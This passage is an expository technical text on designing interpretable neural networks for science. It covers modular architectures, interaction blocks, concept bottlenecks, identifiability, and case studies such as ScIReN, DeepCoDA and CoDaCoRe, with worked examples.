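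Li and colleagues set a higher standard for claims about mechanism. Changing the proposed cause should have the predicted effect, and the explanation should change with cell type or surroundings when those matter. Small changes to irrelevant inputs should barely change the explanation, and other researchers should be able to challenge it with a different kind of experiment. Li and colleagues call this "mechanistic faithfulness", but it is closer to "correspondence" as used in the four premises. The CRISPR experiment on MDM4 is the kind of evidence they ask for.

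They also want stricter requirements for stronger claims. A model that only fills in missing measurements may need only internal tests, while one that recommends drug targets needs independent experiments.

Their minimum list of checks for interpretations includes stability across seeds but not a test with shuffled labels. This is a serious omission for visible networks, because P-NET's scores were stable even when the labels were random. Authors who rank the units of such a network should report each unit's score with shuffled labels next to its score with the real labels.

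## Modularity and the division of a task into readable parts

A visible neural network can have thousands of named units, which is a lot to read even if every name is accurate. A modular network has fewer and larger named parts, and a scientist can often read each module's output without reading its inner weights. For example, a network that predicts crop yield might have one module that estimates soil moisture and another that estimates pest damage.

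Designers arrange modules in three basic ways. In a flat arrangement, the modules work side by side and a final step h combines their outputs. In a sequential arrangement, each module passes its output to the next. In a hierarchical arrangement, some modules contain smaller ones:

flat: y = h(g₁(x₁), g₂(x₂))

sequential: y = g₂(g₁(x))

hierarchical: y = h(g₁(x₁), g₂(g₃(x₂), g₄(x₃)))

DeepCoDA and ARGMINN are both sequential. In DeepCoDA, one module computes log-contrasts of gut bacteria and another weights them for each patient. In ARGMINN, a network for DNA sequences, one module detects short patterns and the next combines them.

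### Separate connections and separate jobs

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) distinguish structural from functional modularity in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*. A network is structurally modular if its units form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. It is functionally modular if the groups do different jobs fairly independently. A designer can impose structural modularity directly, but interpreting the network depends on functional modularity.

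Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether dividing a network's structure also divides its function. They built a network from two halves of 100 units each and showed each half a different handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each half needs only the parity (odd or even) of the other half's digit, so the task divides naturally between them.

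They varied p, the fraction of the possible connections between the halves that the network had. The structural modularity of this network is

Q = ½(1 − p)/(1 + p)

which is 0 when every unit connects to every other and 0.5 when the halves are completely separate. They measured specialization in three ways: how well each half could identify each digit after they retrained only its last connections, where in the network the most useful weights for each digit were, and how closely each half's activity followed each digit.

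All three measures increased with Q, but two of them began to rise only above Q = 0.49, where the network had fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the halves. At Q = 0.35, with about 18% of those connections, the halves showed little or no specialization. A drawing of that network would show two clear groups, but it would be wrong to label each group with one of the two digits.

In later experiments, reported in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), specialization emerged only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and mainly when the network had very limited resources. Even a separable task may not be enough. In a memory task with two independent channels, described in *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, networks mixed the channels unless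 training also penalized the information shared by two groups of units.

Researchers can also encourage modules to specialize by controlling how a network uses them. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) trained networks to sort photographs into 100 classes and divided one layer of 512 units into four modules. In one version, a penalty made the weights cluster within modules. In another, only the module with the strongest response to a photograph stayed active, and a penalty favored a clear choice of module for each photograph and balanced use of the modules overall.

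They then measured how much the strongest module revealed about a photograph's class, on a scale from 0 to about 1.39. An ordinary network scored 0.04, the clustered one 0.05 and the competitive one 0.65. The three networks' accuracies differed by only about one percentage point. Some modules in the competitive network responded mainly to dogs or vehicles, but the training did not specify those categories, so a person has to name the modules afterwards, as with other learned features.

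### Blocks that separate interactions

Two inputs interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) gives the example of physicists who want to know which factors jointly provide evidence for a new particle.

Ordinary networks tend to mix separate interactions. Tsang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)*, trained networks on y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. With an L1 or L2 penalty, most units in the first hidden layer kept the two products separate. But in the second layer, nearly every unit that used either product depended on all four inputs, so a reader could not tell that x₁ and x₃ have separate effects.

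Their design, NIT, divides the network into blocks above the first layer of weights. The blocks exchange no information, and the network adds up their outputs, so this is a flat arrangement. Each block has one gate per input, which training pushes towards 0 (closed) or 1 (open). The number of open gates, k, is the number of inputs that the block uses. Training adds this penalty to the prediction error:

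max(largest k − K, 0) + λ × (average k of the blocks in use)

K is the largest number of inputs the designer wants in one block. If K is 2, a single block with all four inputs has a penalty of 2 + 4λ, while two blocks with two inputs each have a penalty of 2λ. Once the blocks are small enough, training fixes the gates and refits the remaining weights without the penalty. NIT kept the two products in separate blocks and predicted about as well as an ordinary network.

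The result is an additive model with interactions. On real data, Tsang and colleagues compared it with a model that has only single-input curves and with an ordinary network:

| Prediction | Measure | Curves only | NIT, K = 2 | NIT, larger K | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | Error | 0.506 | 0.448 | 0.43 (K = 4) | 0.445 |
| Bicycle rentals | Error | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.240 (K = 4) | 0.22 |
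| Return to intensive care | AUC | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 (K = 6) | 0.771 |

A scientist can plot a block with two inputs as a heat map but has no simple way to plot one with four. Limiting blocks to two inputs reduces accuracy only slightly for house prices and intensive care, but for bicycle rentals it gives an error about 40% higher than the ordinary network's.

In one heat map for intensive care, the chance of return fell as a score of mortality risk rose. Tsang and colleagues confirmed the same pattern in the patient records. This may be because patients who die never return, in which case the block describes the records correctly but is a poor guide to who has recovered.

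Tsang and colleagues also acknowledge that training may not find the correct interactions, and that several blocks may learn the same one. As in other additive models, a two-input block can also learn the main effects of its inputs, so its heat map may show these effects as well as the interaction.

### Modules that a reader can see

NIT needs a designer to choose the number of blocks in advance. Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced, starts with an ordinary network and encourages modules to form. Long connections in a brain take up energy and space. To imitate this, the method gives each unit a position and penalizes each weight in proportion to the length of its connection:

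loss = prediction error + λ × Σ d|w|, where d = A|Δ| + y

Here Δ is the sideways distance between two units as a fraction of the layer's width, and y is the distance between layers. The biases have a similar penalty. If A is 0, the weight penalty is an ordinary L1 penalty. For learning formulas, Liu and colleagues set A to 2 and y to 0.1. A connection straight to the next layer then has a length of 0.1, while one that crosses half the layer's width has a length of 1.1, so the penalty for the same weight is eleven times as large.

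Because training changes the weights in small steps, a useful unit can get stuck far from the units it connects to. Every 200 training steps, the program therefore takes the units with the largest total weights, tests whether swapping each with another unit in its layer would reduce the penalty, and makes the swap that reduces it most. Each unit keeps its connections when it moves, so the predictions stay the same.

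One network had to compute both x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. After training, it had split into two unconnected parts, one for each formula. Another learned √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), and one of its layers had a single active unit, whose value closely followed the sum under the root. A scientist who did not know these formulas could have seen their structure in a drawing of the network. Making the networks modular lowered accuracy on handwritten digits only from 98.5% to 98.0%, but it raised the error on the square-root formula about elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013.

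Visible modules do not always have separate functions. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59, where 58 + 3 = 2, formed three modules. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but the modules must depend on one another more than that comparison suggests. If each could usually compute the answer alone, the remaining two would usually still produce it after one was removed.

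Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared full brain-inspired modular training with four simpler methods on handwritten digits. An automated search looked in each network for units that detect circles, which an 8 has and a 3 lacks, and units that detect straight lines. For circles, the gap between the output of the selected units and that of the whole network was 1.27 with the full method and 2.34 with an L1 penalty alone. For straight lines, the gaps were 1.33 and 1.38, a difference well within the margin of error.

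The search was less than 2% faster than with the L1 penalty alone, while swapping units raised the memory needed for training by about half. Nainani also warns that fitting a network into few units may cause each unit to respond to several unrelated features, which would make a small module harder to name than a large one.

### Concepts and prototypes

Designers who know which intermediate quantities they want can assign them to a layer. In a concept bottleneck, a sequential kind of concept-based network, the module that predicts the answer receives only the predicted concepts. When the modules train together, training typically minimizes

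answer error + λ × concept error

so it needs labels for the concepts as well as for the answers.

A prototype layer compares each input with typical examples instead. An encoder turns the input into a list of numbers h, and each prototype p is a list of the same length. The layer then computes a similarity such as exp(−‖h − p‖²). An input at distance 0 from a prototype scores 1, and one at distance 2 scores about 0.02. A weighted sum of these scores gives the answer, so a biologist can see which known cells a new cell resembles. But the encoder determines what counts as similar, and Zheng and colleagues exploited this weakness with their altered digits.

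A concept's value can also carry information that its name does not cover, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a network diagnoses skin lesions, and its only concept is whether the border is irregular, although color matters too. For lesions with irregular borders, the concept module could output 0.9 if they are dark and 0.7 if they are pale. Both values round to 1, so both count as correct, but the answer module can separate dark lesions from pale ones with a cutoff of 0.8. A dermatologist would attribute the whole effect to the border, although part of it comes from color.

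Rounding the concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches the answer module would close this channel. A drop in accuracy after rounding suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, because a value of 0.6 may only reflect a blurred border. The designer can also train a second answer module on the true concept labels. If the predicted concepts give better answers than the true ones, they must contain information that the true labels lack.

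Without labels, training has to separate the concepts by itself, which researchers call unsupervised disentanglement. One approach, which Soelistyo and Lowe used for images of cells, is to penalize statistical dependence between the learned features. In general, this cannot identify the right features. Suppose that the size s and brightness b of cells vary independently and that both follow a standard bell curve. Now mix them:

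u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

The mixtures u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A decoder can recover s as (u + v)/√2 and b as (u − v)/√2, so it can generate exactly the same images from either pair. The designer therefore cannot tell from images alone, however many there are, that s and b are the meaningful features. That requires labels for some cells or a further assumption about how the features affect the images.

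### Right answers from wrong modules

A network can learn the wrong concepts even when a fixed, known rule combines them. Suppose a network predicts from photographs whether each plant is dry and whether it is infected, and the rule counts a plant as stressed if either is true. If the training labels record only stress, the network can label every infected plant as dry and still classify every plant's stress correctly. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. A farmer who relied on the network to decide which plants to water would water infected ones.

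Numerical modules have a similar problem. If the model's output is the product a(x)b(z), then c·a(x) and b(z)/c fit equally well for any nonzero c. For example, module outputs of 6 and 2 give 12, and so do 3 and 4. A negative c reverses the direction of both modules, so a high value from a module named "growth" could mean slow growth.

If x and z can vary independently and neither module's output is ever zero, this is the only ambiguity. Suppose another pair of modules, a′ and b′, gives the same products. Then

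a′(x)/a(x) = b(z)/b′(z)

The left side does not depend on z and the right side does not depend on x, so both must equal a constant c. A scientist can then trust the shape of each module's response but not its units or sign. If the modules share an input, however, c can be any nonzero function of that input, so the shapes are uncertain too.

### Learning the unknown parts of a soil model

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)*, describe such a case. Ecologists model the carbon that an ecosystem releases through respiration as

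R = B × Q^((t − 15)/10)

where B is the base rate, t is the air temperature in °C, and Q is the factor by which respiration rises for every 10 °C. A network estimates B from sunlight and temperature, while Q is a single number that training also has to find.

Suppose the true values are B = 4 and Q = 1.5, so that respiration is 4 at 15 °C, 6 at 25 °C and 9 at 35 °C. A model with Q = 3 can match all three values exactly if its B is 4, 2 and 1 respectively. A reader would then conclude that the base rate falls sharply as temperature rises, when it is actually constant.

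ScIReN has three modules in sequence. A readable encoder estimates the unknown parameters from measurements, using an additive model or a small Kolmogorov-Arnold network. A constraint layer keeps each parameter in a plausible range. A fixed scientific model computes the outcome from the parameters. The constraint layer is linear between its limits. If the range is 2 to 8, encoder outputs of −3, 0 and 3 become 2, 5 and 8, while outputs below −3 become 2 and outputs above 3 become 8. An S-shaped function would also respect the range, but the encoder would then have to learn a curve to represent a linear relationship between a measurement and a parameter.

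In the main application, the scientific model tracks carbon in 140 pools, one for each of seven types of material at each of 20 depths. The change in carbon in each pool equals inflow minus outflow. Fan and colleagues assume that inflow equals outflow, which lets them solve for all the pools at once. Scientists cannot directly observe the model's 21 parameters, such as the rates at which carbon moves between pools.

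Fan and colleagues therefore tested the method on simulated data with known parameters. In the results below, an R² of 1 is perfect, and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average:

| Simulated task | Encoder | Constraint layer | R² for outcome | R² for hidden parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiration | Opaque | Curved | 0.948 | −0.265 |
| Respiration | Opaque | Linear | 0.961 | 0.949 |
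| Respiration | Readable | Linear | 0.961 | 0.993 |
| Soil carbon | Opaque | Curved | 0.996 | 0.226 |
| Soil carbon | Opaque | Linear | 0.995 | 0.721 |
| Soil carbon | Readable | Linear | 0.999 | 0.989 |

The errors in the parameters barely show in the outcome column. The opaque encoder with a curved constraint layer predicted soil carbon almost perfectly but recovered the parameters poorly, even though the equations after the encoder were correct.

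The linear constraint layer accounts for much of the improvement, especially for respiration. The tests also suited the readable encoder, because Fan and colleagues generated the soil parameters as sums of simple curves of a few inputs, the form that the encoder and its penalties favor. When they removed the respiration model's penalty on the number of important connections, R² for the hidden parameter fell from 0.999 to 0.875, while R² for the outcome barely changed. The preference for few inputs therefore helped greatly in finding the right parameter values, but it would help less if the true relationships involved many inputs.

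On real soil measurements from the United States, the readable version had an R² of 0.58, compared with 0.59 for the best opaque one. Some of its relationships agreed with existing knowledge, such as faster vertical movement of carbon in warmer places. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the true parameters are unknown. Fan and colleagues also found that the encoder was somewhat sensitive to its starting weights.

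### Separating solvent from solute

Chemists use thin-layer chromatography to study the polarity of molecules, which depends on how their electric charge is distributed. They put a spot of a compound, the solute, on a plate coated with silica, and a solvent rises up the plate, carrying the compound with it. They then measure the retardation factor Rf, the distance the compound travels divided by the distance the solvent travels. Rf depends on both the solute and the solvent. In *Unsupervised Hierarchical Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Property Modeling in Complex Multi‐Variable Systems*, Lou, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to separate the contributions of the two substances.

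They used 4,944 measurements of 387 compounds. One module receives the proportions of five solvents and returns a single number, Ψ. Another receives 18 features of the compound, mostly counts of chemical groups, and returns ξ. The two modules share no weights, and a further part of the network combines their outputs. After training, a program searched for a short formula to replace that part and found

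Rf = σ(5.15Ψ + 5.15ξ + 1.55)

where σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula has an R² of 0.908.

The modules form a hierarchy. Lou and colleagues divided the solute module into one module for the chemical groups in a compound and another for how those groups are arranged, then divided the chemical-group module into five more. The formulas at the lower levels are much longer, and Lou and colleagues do not intend people to interpret them directly.

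The wiring ensures that Ψ depends only on the solvent, but it does not fix the scale of Ψ. As with the curves of an additive model, a constant can move from one index to the other without changing any prediction. Different trained networks produced different indices with similar accuracy, which Lou and colleagues compare to a change of units. They also reversed the sign of an index whenever its coefficient was negative.

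The order of the solvents is more informative than the values. Methanol has the highest Ψ, followed by ethyl acetate, diethyl ether, dichloromethane and hexane, the order chemists would expect from how strongly each sticks to silica. Even the relative sizes of the values may be unreliable. For pure methanol, the solvent module gives 0.60, but the formula that Lou and colleagues fitted to Ψ gives 4.65. For the other four solvents, the two differ by at most 0.17. The methanol values probably differ so much because methanol made up only 1.4% of the solvent on average, so both values for pure methanol are extrapolations.

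In a survey of 100 chemists, 97 said that the indices matched their expectations. This is good evidence that the intended users can interpret the model, but weaker evidence that the interpretation is correct, because chemists had also chosen how to group the inputs. The accuracy figures also call for some caution, because the random split divided the measurements rather than the compounds, so the same compound could appear in both the training and the test data.

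### Checking and fixing what a module does

A few direct measurements can remove much of the ambiguity. If the output is a(x)b(z) and the modules have separate inputs, one reliable nonzero measurement of a(x) determines c, and further measurements test whether the module has the right shape. In chromatography, chemists could set Ψ to zero for a reference solvent and compare other solvents with it. Known equations also help, but the respiration example shows that they may still allow errors that cancel.

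Disabling a single module tests whether its label is faithful to what it does. Soligo and colleagues trained agents to move through small grid worlds, using a distance penalty and unit swapping, and modules for different directions of movement emerged. Disabling a module reduced up-and-down moves by 95% in one network and forward-and-backward moves by 83% in another. In a network with a weaker penalty, disabling one module reduced up-and-down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left-and-right moves by only 42%, so the label "left-and-right" fits that module less well. When the modules first emerged, average success had fallen by about 12% in two of the three grid worlds and by less than 1% in the third.

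Such tests need a control, because an ordinary network can show similar apparent specialization. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class of photographs to the module that handled it most often, then removed the modules one at a time. In their competitive network, accuracy fell by 22 percentage points on a module's own classes and by 11 on the others. In an ordinary network with the same division into four groups, it fell by 32 and 22 points, nearly the same difference. The competitive network did clearly better when they applied the method to the next layer, with a difference of 18 points compared with 7 in the ordinary network.

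Researchers can also build interventions into training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduces interchange intervention training, which teaches a network to respond to interventions as a stated causal model would. Suppose the causal model is (a + b) + c, and one module should represent a + b. For the inputs (1, 2, 3), the answer is 6. If the researcher replaces that module's value with its value for (4, 5, 6), the answer should become 9 + 3 = 12, and training penalizes any other output. In three case studies on images and language, networks trained this way followed the causal models most closely and also predicted best. Scientists can use the method to tie a module to a hypothesis, but as with other knowledge constraints, the network's agreement with the hypothesis is not evidence for it.

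Removing one module at a time can still miss modules that duplicate each other. If two modules both carry information about temperature, the predictions may not change when either is removed but will be ruined when both are. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) argues that such interactions between components are probably widespread, because redundancy is common in neural networks. A researcher who finds that removing a module has no effect should remove it together with others before concluding that the network does not use it.

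## A complete design worked through from task to report

DeepCoDA, the network that gives each patient their own weights on log-contrasts of gut bacteria, combines all four design concepts. Three of its designers later wrote the workflow for building such networks and used DeepCoDA as their case study, so readers can follow the design from the original task to the final report.

### Working backwards from the prediction

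Organic chemists often plan a synthesis backwards, starting from the molecule they want and breaking it down on paper into materials they can easily get. Quinn and colleagues named their workflow "model retrosynthesis" after this method. The target is a prediction task, and the starting materials are standard network layers and the four design concepts.

The designer asks these questions in order:

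1. Which processes, each understandable to a person, contribute to the prediction? Each becomes a module.
2. How do the modules relate to one another? For example, they may work in sequence or side by side, and the network may add or multiply their outputs.
3. For each module, what do we want to interpret?
4. How can the model represent it?
5. Which existing kinds of layer can produce that representation?
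6. What further constraints would make the network learn it properly?

The first two questions form a top-down stage, which the designer can skip if the task is simple. Known causes and effects are a good guide to arranging the modules, but the designer may have to guess if they are unknown. The other questions form a bottom-up stage, in which the designer makes each module's inputs readable and adds localization if it suits the problem. If the network has to learn its own features, Quinn and colleagues suggest convolutional layers, which scan for local patterns, for images and DNA, and fully connected layers with a sparsity constraint for groups of inputs that act together. A module that is still too complicated goes through the top-down stage again. Finally, the designer returns to the whole network and adds constraints within or between modules.

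DeepCoDA is designed to find ratios of bacteria that predict disease and to show how much each ratio matters for each patient. It therefore has two modules in sequence, one that computes the ratios and one that weights them. The first module has to learn the ratios because its inputs are proportions, which are hard to interpret individually, and nobody had defined the right ratios in advance. The second module needs only localization because the ratios it receives are already interpretable. DeepCoDA also constrains the learned quantities to behave like ratios of a few bacteria.

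Quinn and colleagues note that a single module could do both jobs, and they advise choosing the arrangement that is easiest to understand and explain. They applied the workflow to DeepCoDA, which had already been published, so the case study shows that the workflow can describe a finished design. It doesn't show whether following the workflow produces a good one.

### The equations

DeepCoDA's ratio module, called the log-bottleneck, takes the logarithm of each bacterium's proportion x_d and computes a weighted sum:

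z = β₀ + β₁ log x₁ + … + β_D log x_D

If the coefficients β₁ to β_D add up to zero, z is a log-contrast plus a constant. The network has B of these units side by side, each with its own coefficients. A small network with one hidden layer of 16 ReLU units then computes the patient's weights from all the log-contrasts, and the output is

w₁z₁ + … + w_Bz_B

This is a self-explaining network with log-contrasts as its concepts. When the task is to detect a disease, the network predicts that the patient has it if the output is above zero.

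Both modules train together. The loss has three parts:

loss = Σ (prediction − outcome)² + λ_c Σ (sum of a unit's β's)² + λ_s Σ (sum of their absolute values)

The first sum is over patients, and the other two are over the B units. The second term pushes the sum of each unit's coefficients toward zero, and the third is a lasso penalty that favors ratios with few bacteria. In the final design, B is 5, λ_c is 1 and λ_s is 0.01. For example, a unit with coefficients 0.6, −0.5 and 0 would add 0.1² = 0.01 to the second term and 0.01 × 1.1 = 0.011 to the third.

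### Twenty-five data sets

Most studies of gut bacteria are too small to tune a network on, so Quinn, Nguyen and colleagues used 13 data sets to choose the settings and 12 others to test them. The median data set had 220 samples and 885 inputs. On the first 13, they tried 1, 3, 5 and 10 log-contrasts with four strengths of sparsity penalty, and chose a combination that worked well across the group.

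Quinn, Nguyen and colleagues randomly split each data set 20 times, using 90% for training and 10% for testing. For comparison, they trained lasso logistic regressions and random forests on the untransformed data and on three kinds of log-ratio. DeepCoDA performed about as well as these methods. The researchers were not surprised that a neural network failed to clearly beat linear models with so few samples, and their main aim was to add patient-specific weights without losing accuracy.

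The 12 verification sets are a fair test of the settings, with some reservations. Two of them come from the same Crohn's disease study as one of the 13 design sets, so they may not be fully independent. Several have little to do with disease, such as those used to distinguish stool from tongue samples or women from men. With 220 samples, each test set would contain only 22 people, so a single AUC would be very imprecise, which is why 20 splits are needed.

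*Data Augmentation for Compositional Data* (Gordon-Rodriguez, Quinn and Cunningham, 2022) supports the idea that small samples limited DeepCoDA's performance. One of its methods creates artificial training samples by mixing the data of two patients with the same diagnosis. If two bacteria are in the ratio 1:9 in one patient and 1:1 in the other, an equal mixture has them in the ratio 1:3, which is halfway between on a logarithmic scale. On the same 12 verification sets, artificial samples raised DeepCoDA's test AUC by more than 10% for colorectal cancer and more than 20% for type 2 diabetes.

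### Reading two patients

Quinn, Nguyen and colleagues trained DeepCoDA on 220 people with and without inflammatory bowel disease, using 153 kinds of bacteria, and examined two people picked at random. A log-contrast's score is its value multiplied by the patient's weight. For patient 13, the supplement gives both the scores and the values, so dividing one by the other recovers the approximate weights:

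| Log-contrast | Patient 26: score | Patient 13: score | Patient 13: value | Patient 13: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −15.6 | −7.3 | −2.98 | 2.4 |
| 3 | −3.6 | 8.8 | −4.64 | −1.9 |
| 4 | −1.1 | 7.4 | 5.79 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.1 | −1.76 | −0.1 |
| Sum | −16.5 | 9.5 | | |

Patient 26 has a negative sum, mainly because of log-contrast 2, so the network correctly classifies them as healthy. Patient 13 has a positive sum and does have the disease. Log-contrast 2 also counts towards health for patient 13, but log-contrasts 3 and 4 outweigh it.

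A biologist can then examine the bacteria in log-contrast 3. *Gordonibacter pamelaeae* contributes most to its numerator and *Bacteroides cellulosilyticus* to its denominator. Quinn, Nguyen and colleagues interpret a negative value, such as patient 13's −4.64, as a sign that the denominator bacteria dominate. This interpretation holds only if the constant β₀ is close to zero, because a large negative constant could make the value negative by itself. Patient 13's weight is also negative, so the score is positive and counts towards disease.

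Across patients, the weight on log-contrast 4 rises with log-contrast 4 itself, so the score for log-contrast 4 behaves roughly like z₄². The weight on log-contrast 5 is strongly correlated with log-contrast 3, so the score for log-contrast 5 behaves roughly like z₃z₅, an interaction. Quinn, Nguyen and colleagues hope that such familiar expressions will help clinicians trust the model. The expressions are only approximate. Patient 26's score for log-contrast 4 is −1.1, but a positive multiple of z₄² cannot be negative.

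The scores are probably too extreme as well. If the network converts the sum into a probability with the logistic function, the usual choice for two classes, it gives patient 26 a 1 in 15 million chance of having the disease and patient 13 a 99.99% chance. A stool sample can't justify that much certainty. Both people were in the training data, and the network had about 950 adjustable numbers to fit 220 people, so overfitting is a likely explanation.

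### Ratios with 144 bacteria

The sparsity penalty did not keep the log-contrasts sparse. Some of those for bowel disease included 144 of the 153 bacteria. One likely reason is that ordinary training changes coefficients in small steps, so they tend to jump back and forth across zero instead of stopping there. The penalty of 0.01 was also weak.

Quinn, Nguyen and colleagues suggest summarizing each log-contrast by its most prominent bacteria, because the coefficients vary in size. This is reasonable if a few coefficients are much larger than the rest combined. But if two bacteria have coefficients of 0.3 and −0.3, and 142 others have coefficients of 0.02 or −0.02, the two prominent bacteria account for only 17% of the total absolute weight. A label naming only those two would leave out most of the log-contrast.

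### A rule that training can break

The rule that coefficients add up to zero is a soft constraint. Quinn, Nguyen and colleagues describe its weight, λ_c, as very large but set it to 1. If the coefficients of a log-contrast add up to s instead of zero after training, multiplying every abundance by k adds s log k to the log-contrast. If s is 0.2, a tenfold increase in every abundance adds 0.2 × 2.30 = 0.46. Patient 13 has a weight of 2.4 on log-contrast 2, so the score would change by 1.1 even though no bacterium had changed relative to any other.

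Proportions add up to one, so this shift would not affect a network that receives the full set of proportions for every sample. It would matter if a researcher used raw counts, which depend on how deeply the laboratory sequenced each sample, or left out some species and rescaled the rest. It would also matter to a biologist who interpreted the log-contrast in terms of the actual numbers of bacteria in the gut.

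The loss sums the prediction errors over patients but adds the penalty only once, so the same λ_c is a weaker constraint in a data set with 2,070 samples than in one with 124. A researcher should therefore report how far the coefficient sums remain from zero. Subtracting the average coefficient from each coefficient would make the sum exactly zero, but it would also turn zeros into small nonzero numbers. For example, 0.6, −0.5 and 0 would become 0.567, −0.533 and −0.033.

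### One prediction, two sets of scores

The original self-explaining network has a stability penalty that pushes each coefficient towards the output's sensitivity to the corresponding concept. Quinn, Nguyen and colleagues left this penalty out and instead limited the size of the weighting network to make it easier to train on few samples. But without the penalty, the network has more freedom in how it divides a prediction among the log-contrasts.

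For example, the term z₃z₅ can come from giving log-contrast 5 a weight of z₃ or from giving log-contrast 3 a weight of z₅. More generally, for any number a, adding az₅ to w₃ and subtracting az₃ from w₅ changes the output by az₅z₃ − az₃z₅, which is zero for every patient.

With a = −1.08, patient 13's scores would change from (0.5, −7.3, 8.8, 7.4, 0.1) to about (0.5, −7.3, 0, 7.4, 8.9). Both sets add up to 9.5. The strongest evidence of disease is log-contrast 3 in the original set but log-contrast 5 in the alternative, where log-contrast 3 contributes nothing. A biologist would study different bacteria depending on which set they saw, and could not determine from any data which set was right. The stability penalty would have favored some divisions over others, but, as with y = x + xz, it would not have reliably picked the right one.

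Without that penalty, a weight is also a poor estimate of how fast the output would change with its log-contrast. If the score of log-contrast 4 is proportional to z₄², a small increase in z₄ raises the output at a rate of twice the weight. For patient 13, that would be 2.6 per unit instead of 1.3.

If scores like z₄² and z₃z₅ describe the network well, a researcher could replace the weighting module with an explicit formula. With five log-contrasts, the formula would have a constant and 20 coefficients, for five linear terms, five squares and ten products. The product z₃z₅ would have its own coefficient, so nobody would need to assign it to either log-contrast. None of the questions in model retrosynthesis would lead a designer to this alternative, because they cover what the network should represent but not whether the data can determine it.

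### Sparse ratios by discretization

Quinn, Nguyen and colleagues recommended searching for simpler log-contrasts, and their lead author helped to develop a method that finds them. Gordon-Rodriguez, Quinn and Cunningham (2021), in *Learning sparse log-ratios for high-throughput sequencing data*, introduced CoDaCoRe, which sorts the bacteria into a numerator, a denominator and an unused group. It then computes a balance:

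balance = average of log x in the numerator − average of log x in the denominator

All bacteria in the numerator share one coefficient, and all bacteria in the denominator share another. The coefficients sum to exactly zero for any choice of groups, so the zero sum is a hard constraint.

Trying every possible grouping is impractical. With 48 bacteria, there are about 8 × 10²² ways to sort them. CoDaCoRe therefore begins with a soft version of the problem. It gives each bacterium a number between −1 and 1, where positive numbers count towards the numerator and negative ones towards the denominator, and adjusts these numbers by ordinary training. Suppose that four bacteria end up with 0.9, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.8. The soft balance is

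0.75 log x₁ + 0.25 log x₂ − 0.2 log x₃ − 0.8 log x₄

because 0.9 is 75% of the positive total and 0.8 is 80% of the negative one.

CoDaCoRe then discretizes the balance with a threshold t. Bacteria above t go into the numerator, those below −t go into the denominator, and the rest are ignored. A threshold of 0.5 gives log x₁ − log x₄, while 0.25 gives ½ log x₁ + ½ log x₂ − log x₄. After applying each threshold, CoDaCoRe refits the slope and constant that turn the balance into a prediction. By default, it chooses the highest threshold whose cross-validated performance is within one standard error of the best. It then looks for another balance to predict what the first one missed, and stops when a new balance no longer improves the prediction.

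Gordon-Rodriguez and colleagues compared CoDaCoRe with DeepCoDA and other methods on the same 25 data sets, with 20 random splits of each:

| Method | Inputs used | Accuracy | AUC | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoDA | 89.3% | 70.6% | 77.6% | 297 seconds |
| CoDaCoRe, default | 1.9% | 75.2% | 79.5% | 4.5 seconds |
| CoDaCoRe, best-scoring threshold | 6.1% | 77.6% | 82.0% | 9.8 seconds |
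| Lasso on centered log-ratios | 100% | 77.5% | 81.6% | 2.0 seconds |
| Random forest | Not reported | 78.0% | 82.2% | 10.6 seconds |

The lasso in this table counts as using every input because each centered log-ratio divides one bacterium's abundance by the geometric mean of them all. The table shows that very sparse ratios can predict about as well as dense ones. It does not prove that CoDaCoRe predicts better than DeepCoDA, because the standard errors are between two and three percentage points. CoDaCoRe also gives every patient the same coefficients, so these results don't suggest that accurate prediction required patient-specific weights.

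In a separate test, CoDaCoRe had to detect cancer from the activity of 58,037 genes in blood samples from 288 people. It used about three genes and classified 91.0% of the test samples correctly, compared with 87.8% for a lasso with about 22 genes. Since 228 of the 288 people had cancer, always predicting cancer would have been right 79% of the time.

### How far to trust a short ratio

The software's documentation, *CoDaCoRe guide*, shows the output for 975 samples from people with and without Crohn's disease. The leading balance has *Roseburia* and an unnamed group of Clostridiales in the numerator, and *Dialister* and *Aggregatibacter* in the denominator. A high value suggests the person does not have the disease. If a sample has counts of 80 and 50 for the numerator bacteria and 10 and 4 for the denominator bacteria, the balance is ½ log(80 × 50) − ½ log(10 × 4) = 2.30. This balance alone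 has a test AUC of 0.786, and adding a second raises it to 0.805.

This is far easier to read than 144 coefficients, but the list of bacteria still depends on the design. CoDaCoRe can compare the sums of the two groups instead of their averages on a logarithmic scale. Rare bacteria hardly affect a sum, so on the same data this version drops *Roseburia* and selects the more common *Faecalibacterium*.

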